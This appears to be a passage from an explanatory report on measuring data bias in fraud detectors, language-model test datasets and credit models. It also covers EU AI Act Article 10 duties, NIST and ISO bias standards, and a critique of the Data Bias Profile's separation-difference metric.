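Some fraud detectors learn without labels and flag outliers (records unlike the rest) as suspicious. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) ask which data biases matter for these detectors.

Wrong labels drop out, because the detector never trains on labels. (They could still mislead an auditor who tests the detector.) Differences between training and test data drop out too, because the detector searches the same data that it learns from. Four biases remain:

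- One group has fewer records.
- Some of one group's true positives are missing.
- One group's features contain more measurement error, so more of its values look extreme.
- Some members of one group misreport their group and change related details to match.

The last has no counterpart among the six questions in the first section, which assume that Z is correct. It also matters for labelled data, as the example of fraudsters who pose as older people shows.

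Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal rates of true outliers, either 5% or 10%. They added each bias in increasing amounts, for example by deleting up to 80% of one group, and tested four detectors. All four, including one designed to be fair, became unfair under some biases, but which biases made them unfair varied by detector.

Group size has a more direct effect here than in the coin-flip experiment on bank data. A small group whose members differ from the majority in harmless ways occupies a sparse region of the data, and some detectors flag people simply because they fall in such a region. The researchers add that a group can be naturally more varied, or consist of several distinct communities, with the same effect. A detector based on different assumptions might help such a group, but cleaning the data would not.

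### Data made of text

Collections of text for testing language models raise a different difficulty, because a sentence may only mention a group, whereas a bank record belongs to a person with an age and a sex. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose four measures for such collections in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*.

Representativeness bias compares the share of each group in the dataset, P_D, with its share in a reference population, P_P:

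D = Σ P_D(a) · log[P_D(a)/P_P(a)].

It is zero if all the shares match. BBQ, a set of test questions about social stereotypes, under-represents Indigenous people, who account for under 2% of its content but about 5% of the US population, by the survey's figures.

This measure is poor at detecting when small groups are missing. If a dataset omits a 5% group entirely and keeps the others in proportion, D is only about 0.05 (with natural logarithms). Zhang and colleagues report 0.16 for WinoBias, whose sentences test whether models link occupations with a gender. WinoBias scores higher because its designers deliberately used 40 occupations equally often, whereas real workforces have many more teachers than sheriffs. D is lowest when a sample matches the population's proportions, but WinoBias needs to cover every occupation.

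Annotation bias is defined as the largest difference between groups in the average label. In one dataset, crowdworkers labelled tweets in African-American English offensive nearly twice as often as tweets with parallel meanings in standard American English. This difference is good evidence of biased labels because the meanings match. When the texts don't have matching meanings, the formula measures only prevalence disparity, and would count accurate labels as biased whenever the groups' texts really differed in the trait being labelled.

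The other two measures are specific to language. Stereotype leakage measures how much more often a group word and a trait word appear together than they would by chance:

log[P(g, t)/(P(g) · P(t))].

If "she" appears in 50% of the word pairs, "nurse" in 10% and both in 8%, the ratio is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, meaning the two words appear together 1.6 times as often as chance would produce. Differential metric bias is a difference between groups in the average score from an automatic tool, such as one that rates how toxic a sentence is. The difference may come from the tool rather than the text. The list has no separate category for selective labels or prevalence, so it is better suited to collections designed to test a model than to records about people.

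### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for the training, validation and test data of "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring. The entry on credit scoring excludes fraud detection, so the bank's account-opening model would probably fall outside the rules.

No provider has to comply with Article 10 yet. The European Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postpones the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but leaves their data-governance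 duties unchanged. The remaining high-risk rules, for systems built into regulated products, follow in August 2028. The Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly provide extra time.

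The duties in Article 10 match the statistical conditions only in part:

| Duty | Condition it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data must be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose | Under-representation | How small a share, or how few records, is too few |
| Data must be free of errors and complete, "to the best extent possible" | Label noise and missing records | How to find errors without true labels |
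| Providers must state what the data are supposed to measure | A wrong target, such as costs in place of illness | Whether the stand-in is good enough |
| Data must suit the place and setting of use | Differences between training and use | Changes after the provider has chosen the data |
| Providers must look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate them | Feedback, such as retraining on blocked accounts, and in principle any other condition | Which biases matter, how to measure them and how much is acceptable |

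Article 10 does not name prevalence disparity, and meeting its requirements would not remove such a disparity. For example, a complete, representative and error-free dataset would still contain a real difference in fraud rates between groups, and a model trained on it could have very unequal error rates.

Article 10 also does not name class-conditional differences. Its requirement for "appropriate statistical properties" with regard to the groups concerned could cover features that work less well for one group. But a provider could fully meet the duty on errors and still have this problem, because the records never contained the missing information.

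Selective labels do not fit well under completeness, because a lender cannot complete its records on rejected applicants without lending to some of them. The closest provision to evasion is in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and attempts to manipulate a system.

Testing for almost any of these biases requires data on which groups people belong to. The 2024 text of Article 10 therefore lets providers exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the amendments would have moved this permission to a new article and extended it beyond high-risk systems, so providers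 should rely on the amended text on this point rather than the 2024 version.

### Standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting standards on managing bias (prEN 18283) and on the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284), but following a draft does not create this presumption.

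Documents from NIST and ISO are broader than Article 10 but no more exact. NIST's 2022 publication divides bias into systemic bias, from institutions and history; statistical and computational bias, from data and algorithms; and human bias, from people's judgement. ISO/IEC TR 24027, published in 2021, distinguishes human cognitive bias, data bias and bias introduced by engineering decisions.

The health-cost case would fall under more than one heading in both classifications. In NIST's terms, unequal access to care is systemic, but a hospital's use of costs as a label is also a statistical error and a human choice. This helps in working out who should act, but is less useful for choosing a correction, because NIST's statistical category includes both unrepresentative samples and wrong labels. ISO's report describes something close to a class-conditional difference, which it calls "informativeness",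 but lists it under engineering decisions, so a team that examined only the data headings would miss it.

### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues object that the law requires providers to look for bias but does not specify how. They propose a Data Bias Profile, made up of three numbers that a provider can calculate without a separate set of correct labels. Let a be the advantaged group and d the disadvantaged one.

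Representation difference is the gap between their shares of the records:

RD = P(Z = a) − P(Z = d).

Proxy strength is the same measure as in the deletion experiments. It depends heavily on the type of image. Jones and Glocker predicted sex almost perfectly from chest X-rays (0.98 or 0.99) but much less well from retinal photographs (0.64).

Separation difference is meant to detect label bias. Let C(a, d) be the chance that a model ranks a random positive from group a above a random negative from group d. Then

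SD = ½[C(a, d) − C(d, a) + C(a, a) − C(d, d)].

All the positives and negatives here are the recorded ones.

To test the profile, the researchers added one bias at a time, deleting records or flipping labels as before, or adding an artificial feature that revealed the group. They left the bias in the test data too, unlike in their fairness experiments, because a provider would seldom have clean data to test on. Each number rose with the bias it was designed for and stayed roughly level under the other two, except on COMPAS, where the separation difference barely rose when labels were flipped.

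They then compared profiles for two datasets from the deletion experiments, Adult (the income data) and Folktables (the employment data).

| | Adult, married and unmarried people | Folktables, white and non-white people |
|---|---|---|
| Representation difference | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| Separation difference | High | Low |
| Proxy strength | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Positive labels (advantaged / disadvantaged) | 45% / 7% | 57% / 50% |
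| Effect of removing the strongest proxy | Much less unfairness | Almost none |

The profile does not include positive labels. Ceccon and colleagues used their profiles to predict correctly that a model would be less fair on Adult, and that removing a proxy would help there but not on Folktables.

The representation difference is the weakest guide to unfairness of the three. It is near zero for Adult, where models were very unfair, and large for Folktables, where they were much fairer. It also measures the difference in group sizes, not under-representation. Its sign is easy to get wrong. The paper lists white defendants as 60% of the COMPAS data, but they are 40% in ProPublica's counts, which would change the difference from 0.20 to −0.20.

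### What the separation difference measures

Rearranging the formula shows why a high separation difference is weak evidence of wrong labels:

SD = ½{[C(a, d) − C(d, d)] + [C(a, a) − C(d, a)]}.

Each square bracket compares the two groups' positives against the same negatives, so the score is high whenever a model tends to rank the disadvantaged group's positives lower, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model relies on a sign that appears in 80% of positives and 20% of negatives. (The numbers are invented, and ties count as half.)

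| Situation | Separation difference |
|---|---|
| All labels are correct. Prevalence is 50% in group a and 20% in group d, and the model can recognise the groups. | 0.16 |
| All labels are correct and prevalence is equal, but the sign appears in only 60% of group d's positives. | 0.10 |
| Prevalence is equal, but half of group d's positives have the wrong label. The model cannot recognise the groups. | 0 |

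In the first case, the model correctly gives everyone in group d a lower probability. A positive from group a outranks a negative from group d 96% of the time, but a positive from group d outranks a negative from group a only 64% of the time. In the second case, a real class-conditional difference raises the score. In the third, the people still labelled positive in group d are a random sample of its true positives, so the model ranks them the same way as group a's positives. The score therefore stays at zero no matter how many labels are wrong.

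The high separation difference for Adult is therefore ambiguous. Ceccon and colleagues interpret it as considerable label bias, but accurate labels could also produce a high score, because high incomes are much more common among married people in the data and other features reveal marital status almost perfectly.

The third case may also help explain COMPAS, where the features are only weak proxies for race. It cannot be the whole explanation, because proxies are about as weak in Folktables, and the score there did rise when labels were wrong. A low score does not prove that labels are correct. A court with biased arrest records could get a low score because its model cannot identify the group that the records misrepresent.

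Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish a biased dataset from an accurate one in which groups naturally differ. They recommend combining the numbers with arguments about where the data came from. Their profile would be more informative if it included the prevalence in each group. Any provider that can calculate the separation difference already has these figures. An analyst could then see whether a high score might come only from a recorded difference in prevalence, though not whether that difference was real.

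A larger study supports including both proxy strength and prevalence. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, tested seven methods for making models fairer on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, drawn from 44 datasets. No method was consistently best, and many changes from an ordinary model were tiny. The researchers then tried to predict each method's effect on equalised odds from the properties of the data. Proxy strength influenced the effect of all seven methods, while the difference in prevalence was important for some and negligible for others. This is evidence that these measures can help a developer choose a method, but not that they can identify the cause of a bias.

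The profile also has no thresholds to distinguish mild bias from excessive bias. A provider could use it to compare two candidate datasets or to document how one dataset changes between versions, but not to show that a dataset is "sufficiently representative" or free enough of errors to satisfy Article 10.
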